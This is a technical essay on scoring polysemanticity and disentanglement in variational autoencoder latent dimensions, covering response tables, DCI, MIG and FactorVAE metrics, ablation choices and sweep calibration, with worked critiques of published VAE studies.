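Comparing mixtures across seeds requires a score for each unit that reflects how many factors it encodes. When the factors have labels, as in dSprites, this score can be computed from a table of responses.

### The response table

The table has one row per unit and one column per factor. The procedure for filling it in is:

1. Take an image and change one factor, such as size, while every other factor keeps its value.
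2. Run both images through the network and record how far each unit's value moves. For a latent dimension, this value is usually the posterior mean μ, which contains no sampling noise.
3. Repeat this for many images and average the absolute changes. The average is R(i, j), the response of unit i to factor j.
4. Divide each row by its sum. This gives p(i, j), the share of the unit's response that belongs to each factor.

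Step 3 uses absolute changes because signed changes can cancel. The earlier merged code put a small square at −1.5, a large square at −0.5, a large heart at 0.5 and a small heart at 1.5. Enlarging a square moves the unit by +1 and enlarging a heart moves it by −1, so a signed average would show no response to size. The absolute average is 1. Changing the shape moves the unit by 3 when the shape is small and by 1 when it is large, an average of 2. Shape therefore accounts for two thirds of the total response and size for one third.

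The size of each change matters too, because factors have different numbers of steps. Suppose a unit's value is 2x + s, where x is horizontal position in 32 steps from 0 to 1, and s is size in 6 steps from 0 to 1. If every change is a single step, the unit's value changes by 0.06 for position and 0.2 for size, so size accounts for 76 per cent of the response. If the values before and after each change are drawn at random, the average changes are 0.69 for position and 0.39 for size, so position accounts for 64 per cent. Random draws are usually better, since they reflect how much each factor changes the unit's value across the whole dataset.

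### DCI and the mutual information gap

Many researchers fill in a similar table without changing any factor. They train a probe, a small separate model, to predict each factor from the code, and record how heavily it relies on each latent dimension. Eastwood and Williams based the DCI scores on this idea in 2018. The letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, restate the definitions. R(i, j) is now the importance of dimension i for predicting factor j, scaled so that each column sums to 1. With K factors, and with the shares p calculated along each row as before, the disentanglement score of dimension i is

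D(i) = 1 − H(i) / ln K, where H(i) = −Σ p(i, j) ln p(i, j), summed over the factors j

H(i), the entropy of the row, is zero when the dimension matters for only one factor, which gives D(i) = 1, and ln K when it matters equally for all of them, which gives D(i) = 0. The overall score is the average of D(i) over the dimensions, weighted by each dimension's share of the total importance. Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns, so it is high when each factor depends on a single dimension. Informativeness is the probe's accuracy.

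Chen and colleagues introduced the mutual information gap (MIG) in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018). The mutual information I(z; v) between a latent dimension z and a factor v is the amount by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about v. For each factor, MIG takes the two dimensions with the most information about it and calculates

(I(best; v) − I(second best; v)) / H(v)

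where H(v) is the entropy of the factor. The final score is the average over all factors.

The two scores can disagree completely. The table shows both scores for four codes. Each code stores two independent factors, shape and size, and each factor has two equally common values.

| Code | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension per factor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both factors merged in one dimension, the other unused | 1 | 0 | 1 |
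| Two dimensions, rotated by 45 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each factor copied into two dimensions | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A latent dimension that fully encodes two factors can have a perfect MIG of 1 and a DCI disentanglement of 0. In the example, shape and size each have an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The merged dimension carries all of this information about both factors and the unused dimension carries none, so both gaps equal 1. A probe that can handle the uneven levels relies entirely on the merged dimension for both factors. That dimension therefore has an importance of 1 for each factor, which gives each a share of 0.5 and the row its maximum entropy.

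MIG measures whether a code is compact, not whether it is modular, so it cannot detect this kind of polysemanticity. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) draws the same distinction, noting that any one-dimensional code for rectangles of varying length and width keeps each factor in one dimension, even if that dimension mixes the two. The paper still finds no fault with MIG, because it tests MIG only against the compactness criterion.

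The problem also occurs in trained models. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that a large weight on the KL term put the information about all factors into one latent dimension and produced a high MIG. The researchers excluded such cases from their experiments. The dimension in which Shi found both shape and size could likewise score well on MIG for both factors.

The copied code shows the opposite disagreement if the probe divides importance evenly between the copies. Something similar may have happened in the enlarged version of the VAE study by Roy and colleagues, which trained six architectures on five datasets. On Shapes3D, DIP-VAE-II, a variant that penalises correlations between latent dimensions, averaged 0.867 on DCI disentanglement but only 0.089 on MIG. It had ten dimensions for encoding six factors, which left room for copies. The low MIG is no cause for concern about polysemanticity.

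The way a score is calculated can limit its maximum. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes a procedure that many later papers follow. For DCI, it trains boosted decision trees on 10,000 images and tests them on 5,000. For MIG, it sorts the values of each latent dimension into 20 bins. Twenty bins can hold at most ln 20 ≈ 3.00 nats, but each position coordinate in dSprites has 32 values and an entropy of 3.47 nats. A dimension that encodes a coordinate perfectly therefore cannot score above 0.86. For orientation, which has 40 values, the maximum is 0.81. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) uses the same sample sizes and type of tree to score representations learned with diffusion models.

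That paper also reports the FactorVAE score, which is a poor guide to polysemanticity. Calculating it involves fixing one factor across a batch of images, finding the latent dimension that varies least, and training a classifier to predict the fixed factor from that dimension. Sepliarskaia and colleagues constructed a code that scores a perfect 1 even though each of its three dimensions mixes all three factors, with weights of (0.5, 0.4, 0.5), (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). Fixing the first factor reduces the variance of the first dimension by 38 per cent and that of the others by only 24 per cent, so the classifier can always identify the factor. The score requires only that each factor most strongly affect a different dimension.

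DCI disentanglement comes closest to measuring polysemanticity, but it has weaknesses. Entropy is sensitive to many small shares, so in an example from Sepliarskaia and colleagues, a dimension with a share of 0.8 for one of eleven factors and 0.02 for each of the others scores only 0.6. In another of their examples, one dimension captures its factor well and the other captures almost nothing, yet the score is 0.957. The definition by Eastwood and colleagues requires the importances in each column to sum to 1, which they do not in this example. The score is still high, at 0.96, after correcting this, because the scaling removes any sign that the second factor was barely encoded.

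*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of the same weakness, in which DCI disentanglement remained perfect for a code that had lost nine of ten factors. A high disentanglement score means that the dimensions do not mix the factors they encode. Only the informativeness score shows how many factors are missing.

### A polysemanticity score with two contradictory results

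The first version of the VAE study by Roy and colleagues, from May 2025, counted monosemantic units directly from a response table. It compared a standard VAE, a β-VAE with the KL term multiplied by 4, and FactorVAE, each with ten latent dimensions.

| Model | Monosemantic units | Polysemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 27.4% | 0.837 |
| β-VAE | 43.6% | 0.612 |
| FactorVAE | 58.7% | 0.493 |

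Based on these figures, both variants appear to make units more specialised. But the figures cannot cover only the ten latent dimensions of a single model, because the percentages would then be multiples of ten. The count must include hidden units or pool several models.

The formula for the score is a bigger problem. For a unit with responses R to K factors, it is

K × ΣR² / (ΣR)²

With five factors, a unit that responds to only one scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a unit that responds equally to all five scores 5 × 5/25 = 1. This is the reverse of the range the paper states, in which higher values mean more polysemanticity. The formula also cannot give a result below 1, because (ΣR)² is never greater than K × ΣR². All three reported scores are below 1, so they cannot have come from the formula as printed.

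Other formulas could have produced these values. Dividing each row's entropy by ln 5 gives a score from 0, for one factor, to 1, for five equal factors, and the order of the three models would then agree with the percentages. Omitting K from the printed formula instead gives values between 0.2 and 1, but the standard VAE would then have the most specialised units, which contradicts the percentages. Without knowing which formula was used, we cannot tell whether even the order of the three models is right.

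In the enlarged version of the study, polysemanticity scores were about 1.000 for every architecture and dataset, which Roy and colleagues interpret as 100 per cent monosemantic units. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the earlier range of 27 to 59 per cent and attribute the difference to a change in what they measured. They first measured how each neuron's activation responded to a change in a factor, but in the enlarged version they measured how each latent dimension's causal effect strength (CES) was distributed across the factors. A dimension's CES is the average change in the decoder's output when that dimension moves.

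The distinction between activations and effects is reasonable, because a unit can respond to a factor that the decoder then ignores, and measuring effects would correctly leave that factor out. But CES has no distribution across factors. Its formula moves one latent dimension, measures the total change in the pixels, and averages over images, without using factor labels. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, proves that CES does not depend on how the input features are grouped, because the grouping never appears in its definition.

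This suggests a simpler explanation for the scores of 1.000. If the program entered a dimension's single CES value, c, in every column of the response table, the score would be K × Kc²/(Kc)² = 1 for any model, dataset or number of factors. If the program instead averaged CES over groups of images with different factor values, the entries would probably be similar and the score close to 1. In the printed formula, a score of 1 means that a unit responds equally to every factor. The score would then come from a table with no information about factors, and the paper would have reported it as perfect monosemanticity.

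This reconstruction fits the published numbers but is not proven. The code for the analysis would show whether it is correct, and the 2026 follow-up's own code is due to be released on publication. Other results in the enlarged version also conflict with the claim of 100 per cent. Its standard VAE averaged only 0.100 for DCI disentanglement on dSprites, which would be very surprising if every latent dimension encoded a single factor.

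The first version also reports a suspiciously round modularity of exactly 1.000 for the first two convolutional layers of all three models, and concludes that different factors have completely independent circuits there. The enlarged version finds almost no modularity in the early layers. Identical scores across models can result from constant or missing inputs, so it helps to check the response table before interpreting them.

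Neither version reliably estimates how many units in a VAE are monosemantic. Repeating the second analysis properly would require measuring the effect of each latent dimension on each factor separately, for example by training a classifier to predict shape, size and position from the decoded images.

### The effective number of factors

A small change to the formula gives a consistent score. The effective number of factors for a unit is

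N = 1 / Σp²

where p is the share of the unit's response that belongs to each factor. N is 1 for a unit that responds to one factor, 2 for a unit that responds equally to two, and K for a unit that responds equally to all K. The formula printed by Roy and colleagues equals K/N, which is why it runs backwards.

The table compares the scores for two units in a dataset with five factors.

| Response shares | Effective number of factors | D for the row | Printed formula |
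|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 1.53 | 0.54 | 3.27 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 2.45 | 0.35 | 2.04 |

For the first unit, Σp² = 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0009 + 0.0004 = 0.6538, and 1/0.6538 ≈ 1.53. This unit responds mainly to one factor and slightly to the others. The second responds mainly to two. The effective number is easier to interpret than D because it is a count. Squaring also makes it less sensitive to small shares, so adding weak responses hardly changes it. The unit with a share of 0.8 for one factor and 0.02 for each of ten others, which scored only 0.6 on D, has an effective number of 1.55.

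The merged unit for shape and size has shares of 2/3 and 1/3, which give N = 1.8. The three mixed dimensions that received a perfect FactorVAE score have effective numbers of 2.97, 2.97 and 2.88.

The result depends on how the response R is measured. If R is the variance that a factor causes in the unit instead of the average absolute change, the responses are roughly the squares of the earlier ones. The effective number then falls from 1.53 to 1.04 for the first unit and from 2.45 to 2.04 for the second. Both measures are legitimate, but results from one cannot be compared with results from the other.

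There is also no natural boundary between monosemantic and polysemantic units. With a cutoff of 1.5, the first unit is polysemantic if R measures absolute change and monosemantic if it measures variance. A percentage of monosemantic units therefore means little without the cutoff and the response measure. A histogram of N over all active units is more informative and would make errors like a column of identical scores easier to notice.

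A high effective number, N, does not show why a unit is polysemantic. Each dimension of a code rotated by 45 degrees has N = 2. In the superposed code for a heart, a square and an ellipse, adding each shape in turn moves the first dimension by 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives N = 2.67. The second dimension responds equally to the square and the ellipse and not at all to the heart, so its N is 2, the same as in the rotated code.

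### Correlated factors

Correlated factors can lower the score of a perfect code. Suppose shape and size each have two equally common values that match in 90 per cent of images, a correlation of 0.8, and the code gives each factor its own dimension. Because shape predicts size well, the shape dimension also carries 0.53 bits of information about size. The gap for each factor drops from 1 to 0.47, even though each dimension still responds to only one factor.

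Joshi and colleagues studied this effect without training any encoders. They constructed codes directly from known factors, usually with five factors and 1,000 samples, so that any error had to come from the measure. Correlation lowered DCI disentanglement even for codes that separated the factors correctly.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports that correlations between factors have only a small effect on DCI in trained models. On Shapes3D, DCI was 0.837 without correlations and 0.798, 0.806 and 0.801 with one, two and three correlated pairs of factors. These differences are smaller than the standard deviation of 0.105 across the three seeds of the uncorrelated models. Each condition used newly trained models, so the experiment cannot show whether the correlations changed the code or biased the score.

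In principle, a response table avoids this bias. If size changes while shape stays fixed, a dimension that encodes only shape keeps the same value, however strongly size and shape are correlated in the data. But the changed image may be a rare combination that the encoder has hardly seen, so the encoder's response may be unreliable. Some factors also cannot be changed while all the others stay fixed. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit, in which voltage equals current times resistance. Changing the voltage requires changing the current or the resistance, so only two of the three factors can vary freely.

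When interventions are impractical, a conditional test is a good alternative. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) tests whether other factors still influence a latent dimension once the value of its own factor is known. In the example with shape and size, the shape dimension passes because it doesn't depend on size among images of the same shape, while a rotated dimension still varies with size and fails. The test needs enough images for each value of a factor, with enough variation in the other factors.

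### Missing labels

A missing label can make a polysemantic unit look monosemantic. The unit with shares of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 has an effective number of 2.45. If nobody has labelled the second factor, the remaining shares, rescaled to sum to 1, give 1.47. The unit then appears slightly more specialised than the one that responds mainly to a single factor, whose effective number is 1.53. If the missing factor is instead the unit's main one, only the weak responses remain, and the unit looks more polysemantic than it is.

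A partial check for missing factors is to compare images that agree on every labelled factor. If a unit's value still varies among them by more than its noise, the unit responds to at least one unlabelled factor. The check doesn't show how many factors are missing.

Tabular data such as census records has no natural list of factors, so in their follow-up Roy and colleagues grouped the columns by meaning, for example into demographics, education, employment and finance. They shifted one group at a time by 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations and recorded the response of each latent dimension. Their summary score uses the entropy of each dimension's responses across the groups. The paper equates this with DCI completeness, but in DCI the entropy across factors for each dimension is used to score disentanglement.

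To test whether the groups mattered, the researchers also assigned the features to groups at random, ten times for each of 75 models. The average score was 0.138 with the meaningful groups and 0.097 with random ones. Random groups therefore scored about 70 per cent as high, so not all of the 0.138 is evidence of specialised dimensions.

### Noise and inactive units

Inactive latent dimensions can distort all of these scores. Suppose a dimension has σ = 1 and a mean of 0.01 for hearts and −0.01 for squares. The mean identifies the shape perfectly, so in a calculation based on means, the dimension contains all the information about shape. But the decoder receives a sample whose noise is a hundred times larger than the signal, so the sample carries only about 0.00005 nats of information about shape. If another dimension encodes shape properly, the inactive one reduces the gap that MIG measures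 for shape from 1 to 0. Calculating MIG from samples avoids this error but also penalises noise in the active dimensions. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) calculates MIG both ways and finds that it is lower with samples, as expected.

The same dimension would look perfectly monosemantic in the response table, because dividing a row by its sum removes any information about how small the responses are. If the responses are all exactly zero, the division fails. In the enlarged study by Roy and colleagues, inactive dimensions produced rows of zeros and infinite DCI values on MPI3D, a dataset of robot-arm images with seven factors. It is therefore best to remove dimensions whose KL term is close to zero before calculating shares.

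Noise also accumulates across factors. When the unit values are samples, or when the images are photographs that match only approximately, even an unresponsive unit changes a little, and averaging the absolute changes does not cancel this noise. Suppose a unit has a response of 1 to its own factor and a spurious response of 0.05 to each of the others. N is then 1.43 with five factors and 7.9 with 40, although the unit is monosemantic in both cases.

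Pairs of images in which no factor has changed give an estimate of the noise, and one can set responses below that level to zero. Scores also depend on the number of images. Joshi and colleagues scored codes made of random numbers, which should get about zero, and found that every measure they tested rose as the number of dimensions grew relative to the number of samples. Scoring a random code of the same size is an easy way to find out how much of a result comes from this effect.

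A threshold can also remove weak responses that are real. For the unit with shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, discarding everything below 0.05 lowers the effective number from 1.53 to 1.38. Reporting N at several thresholds shows whether a unit's classification depends on the threshold chosen.

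## Ablating and perturbing latent dimensions

A response table shows which factors move a latent dimension, but the decoder may ignore that movement. Measuring the dimension's effect on the output takes four steps:

1. Encode an image and keep the posterior mean of every latent dimension, without sampling noise.
2. Decode these means to get a baseline image.
3. Replace the value of one dimension, leave the others alone, and decode again.
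4. Measure the difference between the two decoded images, and average it over many images.

The baseline is a decoded image because comparing with the original would also count the reconstruction error. A GAN has no encoder, so step 1 is instead to sample a code at random.

### Replacement values

The result depends heavily on the value chosen in step 3.

| Replacement value | What it tests | Main weakness |
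|---|---|---|
| Zero | Loss of the dimension's information | Zero may stand for a category |
| Dataset mean | The same loss, using the best single guess | There may be no images with values near the mean |
| Draw from the prior | Effect on newly generated images | The draw may fall in a gap between clusters |
| Another image's value | Effect of a realistic change | The value may conflict with the other dimensions |
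| Sweep, such as −3 to 3 | The range of possible outputs | Rare values count as much as common ones |

Most of the debate about these choices concerns language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for an internal component and need not be neutral. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) adds that a zero can be unusual enough to strongly affect later parts of the network. That paper favors the mean, as the best estimate of a value that the rest of the network has no access to. Using the mean instead of zero changes little in a well-trained VAE, because its latent dimensions already have a mean of about zero.

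*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen set of inputs. Suppose a latent dimension encodes both shape and size. Replacing its value for a square with values from other squares disturbs the size information but preserves the shape. If the replacement values come from images of the same size, the ablation disturbs the shape information instead. Running both ablations can therefore separate the effects of shape and size, which an unrestricted ablation would mix.

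### When zero stands for a category

In the earlier merged code for shape and size, zero lies between the large square and the large heart, with the small shapes further out. Kalinin shows that the best decoder under squared error outputs the average of the images that could have produced a given code, so at zero it would draw a blend of a large square and a large heart. Setting the dimension to zero therefore makes small shapes large but doesn't change the size of large shapes. Someone who tested only large shapes would conclude that the dimension has no effect on size.

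The blend is also fragile. For two equally common classes with codes centred on −m and m, Kalinin derives the output

a × tanh(z/ℓ), with ℓ = s²/m

where −a and a are the typical images of the two classes and s is the width of each cluster. If the clusters lie five widths from zero, the unit second moment condition gives m ≈ 0.98, s ≈ 0.20 and ℓ ≈ 0.04. The output is an even mixture at z = 0 but more than 99 per cent the second class at z = 0.1. A small error in the estimated mean can thus turn a blend into a clear example of one class.

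If a dimension encodes a row of categories, zero may fall on the middle one when their number is odd, or inside a group when there are many. Shi does not report the order of the 18 combinations of shape and size in the merged dimension. If they ran from squares through ellipses to hearts, with sizes in order within each shape, zero would lie between the third and fourth sizes of ellipse. Ablation would then turn every shape into a medium ellipse, so ellipses would keep their shape.

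For a rare factor, zero can be a good baseline. In the earlier example of a dimension reserved for a shape in 5 per cent of images, the mean code for images without the shape is −0.17, so setting the dimension to zero removes the shape where it appears and changes little elsewhere. The average effect is small because the other 95 per cent of images contribute almost nothing to it, so the effect on images with the shape is worth reporting separately.

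*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a component with the constant that minimises the model's loss. For two equally common classes and squared error, this constant produces an even blend of the two. The method is a reasonable way to measure how much worse the model does without the dimension, but the resulting image belongs to neither class. Replacing the dimension's value with its value from another image usually gives a recognisable shape, which matters if a classifier has to label the result.

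The effect of the choice of replacement value also depends on how change is measured. Let D be the distance between the typical images of the two classes. Ablation to zero changes every image by D/2. Substituting the value from another image changes half of the images by D and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average change is also D/2. But if the measure squares the distances, the averages are D²/4 for ablation to zero and D²/2 for substitution, which makes substitution look twice as strong.

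### Causal effect strength and specificity

In their image study, Roy and colleagues summarise these changes with two numbers. The first is CES, here the average distance between the images decoded before and after dimension i changes:

CES(i) = E ‖D(z) − D(z with dimension i changed)‖

where D is the decoder and the distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. Intervention specificity measures how concentrated the change is:

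S(i) = 1 / (H(i) + ε)

H(i) is the entropy of the squared pixel changes, scaled to sum to 1, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If n pixels change equally, the specificity is 1/ln n. A change spread evenly over all 4,096 pixels of a dSprites image therefore scores 0.12, and a more concentrated one scores higher.

Neither number counts factors. Take a white square of 12 by 12 pixels on a black background. If one latent dimension moves it 6 pixels to the right, 72 pixels turn black and 72 turn white. If another moves it 3 pixels to the right and 4 down, the same numbers of pixels change. In both cases the distance is √144 = 12 and the specificity is 1/ln 144 ≈ 0.20. **A latent dimension that changes one factor can have exactly the same CES and specificity as one that changes two.**

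Specificity can be higher for a polysemantic dimension than for one that controls a single factor. In Shapes3D, a dimension that controls only wall colour changes a large part of the image and gets a low score. A dimension that mixes the object's shape and size changes only pixels around its outline, so it scores higher. Specificity is useful for finding local edits, but it is weak evidence that an edit involves a single factor.

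CES also mixes how much pixels change with how many change, as Roy and colleagues acknowledge. Changing 100 pixels by 1 gives a distance of 10, and so does changing 1,600 pixels by 0.25. Their follow-up uses the mean absolute change per output feature instead, which makes the second change four times as large as the first.

Figures from the two studies are therefore not comparable. For a standard VAE on dSprites, the image study reports a CES of 8.231 and the follow-up reports 0.168. An average distance of 8.231 over 4,096 pixels allows a mean absolute change of at most 8.231/64 ≈ 0.129, which is below 0.168, so the difference in norm alone cannot explain the gap. The networks and the sweeps also differed. The follow-up's specificities for dSprites, between 0.039 and 0.047, are below the minimum of 0.12 that the inverse entropy allows, so it must calculate specificity differently.

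### Effects on individual factors

To express the pixel changes as changes in factors, a predictor trained on labelled images can estimate the shape, size and position in each decoded image before and after the intervention. For a discrete factor, the effect is the share of images whose predicted label changes. For a continuous factor, it can be the average change in the predicted value as a fraction of the factor's range. The results form a table with one row per latent dimension and one column per factor. The effective number of factors from the previous section can then summarise each row.

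Kalinin ran an independent classifier on images decoded from across the latent plane of a VAE trained on handwritten digits. The classifier's confidence helped to locate unrecognisable outputs. Low confidence can come from a mixture of classes, blur or some other decoding error. A confident label does not prove that an image is normal, because images decoded from codes that real images rarely produce can also get one.

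The predictor needs two checks before use. It should give the right labels for unmodified reconstructions, which are often blurrier than the images it was trained on. Its estimate of one factor also shouldn't change when only another factor does. For example, a predictor that estimates size by counting white pixels will wrongly predict a change in size when a square becomes a heart with a smaller area. Testing the predictor on real images that differ in only one factor reveals such errors.

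### Redundant dimensions and joint ablation

A small example shows how the effect table works and how it can mislead. Suppose that shape, size and horizontal position each have two equally common values, and that the code has three dimensions:

- z₁ is −1 for left and 1 for right.
- z₂ is −3 for a small square, −1 for a large square, 1 for a small heart and 3 for a large heart.
- z₃ is −2 for a square and 2 for a heart.

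The decoder places the shape at position z₁. It draws a square if z₂ + z₃ is negative and a heart otherwise. It makes a square large if z₂ is above −2, and a heart large if z₂ is above 2. So z₂ is polysemantic, since it affects both shape and size, and z₃ holds a second copy of the shape information.

The table shows the effects of replacing a dimension's value with its mean, which is zero for all three dimensions, or with its value for a randomly chosen image. The last row shows the effects of replacing z₂ and z₃ together, with both random values taken from the same image.

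| Replaced | Mean: shape | Mean: size | Mean: position | Other image: shape | Other image: size | Other image: position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| z₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| z₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| z₂ and z₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With single mean ablations, z₂ looks monosemantic for size and z₃ looks inactive. The decoder still draws the right shape after any single ablation, because z₂ and z₃ can each determine the shape when the other is zero. Only the joint ablation shows that shape depends on this pair, because every image then becomes a small heart.

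Replacing a unit's value with one from another image reveals part of the redundancy, but it also creates a false effect. Giving a large square the z₃ of a heart makes z₂ + z₃ equal 1, so the decoder draws a heart. But z₂ is still −1, so the heart is small. The size changes even though z₃ holds no information about size, because the two copies of the shape now conflict. This measure therefore gives z₃ an effective number of factors of 2, although it encodes only one.

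A code with ten dimensions has only 45 pairs to test, but larger groups quickly become too numerous. Ablating every dimension except one, and checking which factors survive, takes only ten runs. In the example, z₂ alone preserves shape and size, z₃ alone preserves shape, and z₁ alone preserves position, so this test correctly identifies what each dimension encodes. The test works less well for a rotated code, in which no single dimension is enough to recover a factor. It also produces codes far from those of ordinary images, where the decoder may behave unpredictably.

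Dimensions can interfere with each other as well as compensate for each other. In the superposed code for three shapes, removing one dimension made the square stronger in a scene that also contained a heart. Comparing the effect of removing several dimensions at once with the sum of their individual effects helps find both kinds of interaction.

### Calibrating the sweep

In the March 2026 follow-up, Roy and colleagues argue that the fixed sweep from −3 to 3 is too wide for dimensions whose codes occupy a narrow interval. They instead set dimension d to

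μ(d) + t × s(d), for 51 values of t from −3 to 3

where μ(d) is the image's own code. The scale s(d) is the larger of two spreads: the standard deviation of μ(d) across images, and a typical value of the posterior standard deviation σ(d). If the decoder is locally linear, the fixed sweep overestimates the calibrated CES by a factor of about 1/s(d). The paper describes s(d) ≈ 0.1 as common under strong KL regularisation, which would make the fixed sweep's result ten times too large.

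The unit second moment condition rules out most of this error. In a well-trained VAE, the variance of μ(d) and the mean of σ(d)² add to 1. At least one is therefore 0.5 or more, so the larger spread is at least √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Calibrating the sweep should then lower CES by a factor of at most about 1.4, not 10. The fixed sweep is also centred on zero instead of on the image's own code, which increases the average distance moved by at most 11 per cent. With both effects, the factor is at most about 1.5.

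The problem is visible in the follow-up's own example, a dimension with a posterior variance of 0.01 that the fixed sweep would supposedly test 300 standard deviations from its mean. The standard deviation is 0.1, so the correct figure is about 30. More importantly, this standard deviation measures the spread of the code for one image. The codes of different images have a variance of 0.99 in this example, so s(d) is 0.995 and the correction is half a per cent. Values that look extreme for one image are ordinary for others. Strong KL regularisation also pulls σ towards 1, which makes a small spread less likely.

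Real models satisfy the condition only approximately. *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (Asperti and Trentin, 2020) calls it the variance law and tracks the sum during training. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the sum averaged 1.01 after 50 epochs, fell to 0.92 after 200 and rose to 0.96 after 700. On CelebA it ranged from 0.62 to 1.02 across the listed configurations. Even at a sum of 0.62, the larger spread is at least 0.56, so the correction is at most 1.8. These figures describe whole models, and individual dimensions may deviate further. *Variance Loss in Variational Autoencoders* (Asperti, 2020) recommends the sum as a simple check on training, and checking it is just as useful before a sweep.

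The argument has a gap because the follow-up averages the logarithm of σ², which gives a geometric mean, while the condition involves the ordinary mean of σ². The geometric mean is lower whenever σ varies between images. Suppose σ is 0.1 for half of the images and 1.2 for the other half. The mean of σ² is then 0.725, the standard deviation of μ is 0.52 and the geometric mean of σ is 0.35. The larger of these two spreads sets the correction, which is 1.9. A tenfold correction would need nearly constant μ, very narrow posteriors for most images and extremely wide ones for a few. This is possible but unlikely to be common. Using the root mean square of σ would restore the lower bound of 0.71.

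Calibration can also hide a real effect. For the dimension reserved for a shape in 5 per cent of images, s(d) is 0.73. Starting from an image without the shape, the calibrated sweep runs from about −2.4 to 2.0, but the best decoder draws the shape only above about 2.8. The sweep therefore never produces the shape in the 95 per cent of images that lack it. The fixed sweep does, but only in the last 4 per cent of its range.

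Calibrating the range of a sweep matters much more for an autoencoder without a KL term, because nothing fixes the scale of its latent code. A range of −3 to 3 could be far too wide or far too narrow.

### Tabular data and reconstruction error

Roy and colleagues used the calibrated CES to test whether findings about image VAEs also hold for tabular data. They trained five types of VAE, each with ten latent dimensions, on four tabular datasets and the image dataset dSprites. They used three seeds for each combination, for a total of 75 runs. For the β-VAE, CES averaged 0.043 on the tabular datasets and 0.133 on dSprites. The gap was much smaller for the standard VAE, which averaged 0.135 on the tabular datasets and 0.168 on dSprites.

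CES depends on the units of the features. Multiplying every feature by two doubles CES, so a gap between two datasets may reflect their scaling. The follow-up nevertheless calls comparisons of CES between tables and images unconditionally valid, because CES does not depend on how the features are grouped. The reported reconstruction errors also raise a concern about scaling. The paper says that the dSprites pixels kept their values of 0 and 1, yet the mean squared errors range from 0.245 to 0.271, and a decoder that output 0.5 for every pixel would get 0.25. Since these decoders clearly respond to the code, the errors were probably computed on a different scale from the one described.

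Comparing two models on the same dataset avoids this difficulty.

| Dataset | β-VAE CES | Standard VAE CES | CES ratio | Reconstruction error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.0003 | 0.078 | 0.004 | 1.99 |
| Credit Default | 0.087 | 0.160 | 0.54 | 2.13 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.22 | 2.66 |
| Wine Quality | 0.056 | 0.173 | 0.32 | 2.40 |
| dSprites | 0.133 | 0.168 | 0.79 | 1.06 |

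The β-VAE lost far more of its effect on the tabular datasets than on dSprites. On Adult Income, a set of census records, moving any latent dimension hardly changed the output. The β-VAE's reconstruction error at least roughly doubled on every tabular dataset but barely rose on dSprites. Across all 75 models, CES and reconstruction error had a correlation of −0.886.

This correlation makes CES hard to interpret by itself. Roy and colleagues see poor reconstruction as the mechanism: the KL term limits what the code can hold, so reconstruction gets worse and the decoder has little to respond to. That is plausible, but it also means that CES mostly repeats the information in the reconstruction error. As evidence that CES adds something, they cite three models with similar errors on Credit Default, but the CES values of these models differ only modestly (0.160, 0.157 and 0.183).

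The paper also says that CES differences on dSprites, where errors were similar, produced nine of its eleven significant results. This claim does not hold, because the paper's own methods say those tests pooled all five datasets, and with three seeds the test it used cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.25 on dSprites alone. The follow-up does report that the architectures kept the same order after it removed the part of CES that reconstruction error predicts, although the differences shrank.

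In studying polysemanticity, a very low CES is mainly a reason to exclude a dimension, as is a KL term close to zero, but the cutoff needs care. The image study counted a dimension as active when its CES exceeded 1. On dSprites, all ten dimensions of its β-VAE passed, including one at 1.06, although some of the ten had a KL term close to zero. A fixed sweep can change the decoder's output even along a dimension that the encoder barely uses, so it is best to check both CES and the KL term.

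### Discrete codes

Continuous sweeps can fail on a vector-quantised VAE (VQ-VAE), which replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of vectors (512 in the image study), before decoding. On dSprites, the VQ-VAE had an average CES of 0.166, against 8.231 for the standard VAE, although it reached the lowest reconstruction loss of the six models. One dimension had a CES of 1.12 and the other nine were below 0.2.

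Most of the changes don't alter which codebook entry the decoder receives. Suppose two entries are (0, 0) and (1, 10), and the current code is (0, 0). Moving the first coordinate to 3 leaves the code 3 units from the first entry and 10.2 from the second, so the decoder still receives (0, 0). The first coordinate seems to have no effect, even though the two entries differ in it. The low CES therefore reflects the distances between entries, not what they encode.

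Specificity fails in the opposite direction. It exceeded 200,000 for the VQ-VAE on dSprites, compared with about 0.19 for the continuous models. The image probably often did not change at all, which would make the entropy zero and the score 1/ε. Roy and colleagues instead attribute the high score to changes in extremely small regions of the image, but a specificity of 200,000 would require all but about one three-millionth of the squared change to fall on a single pixel. Specificity should be left undefined below a minimum effect size.

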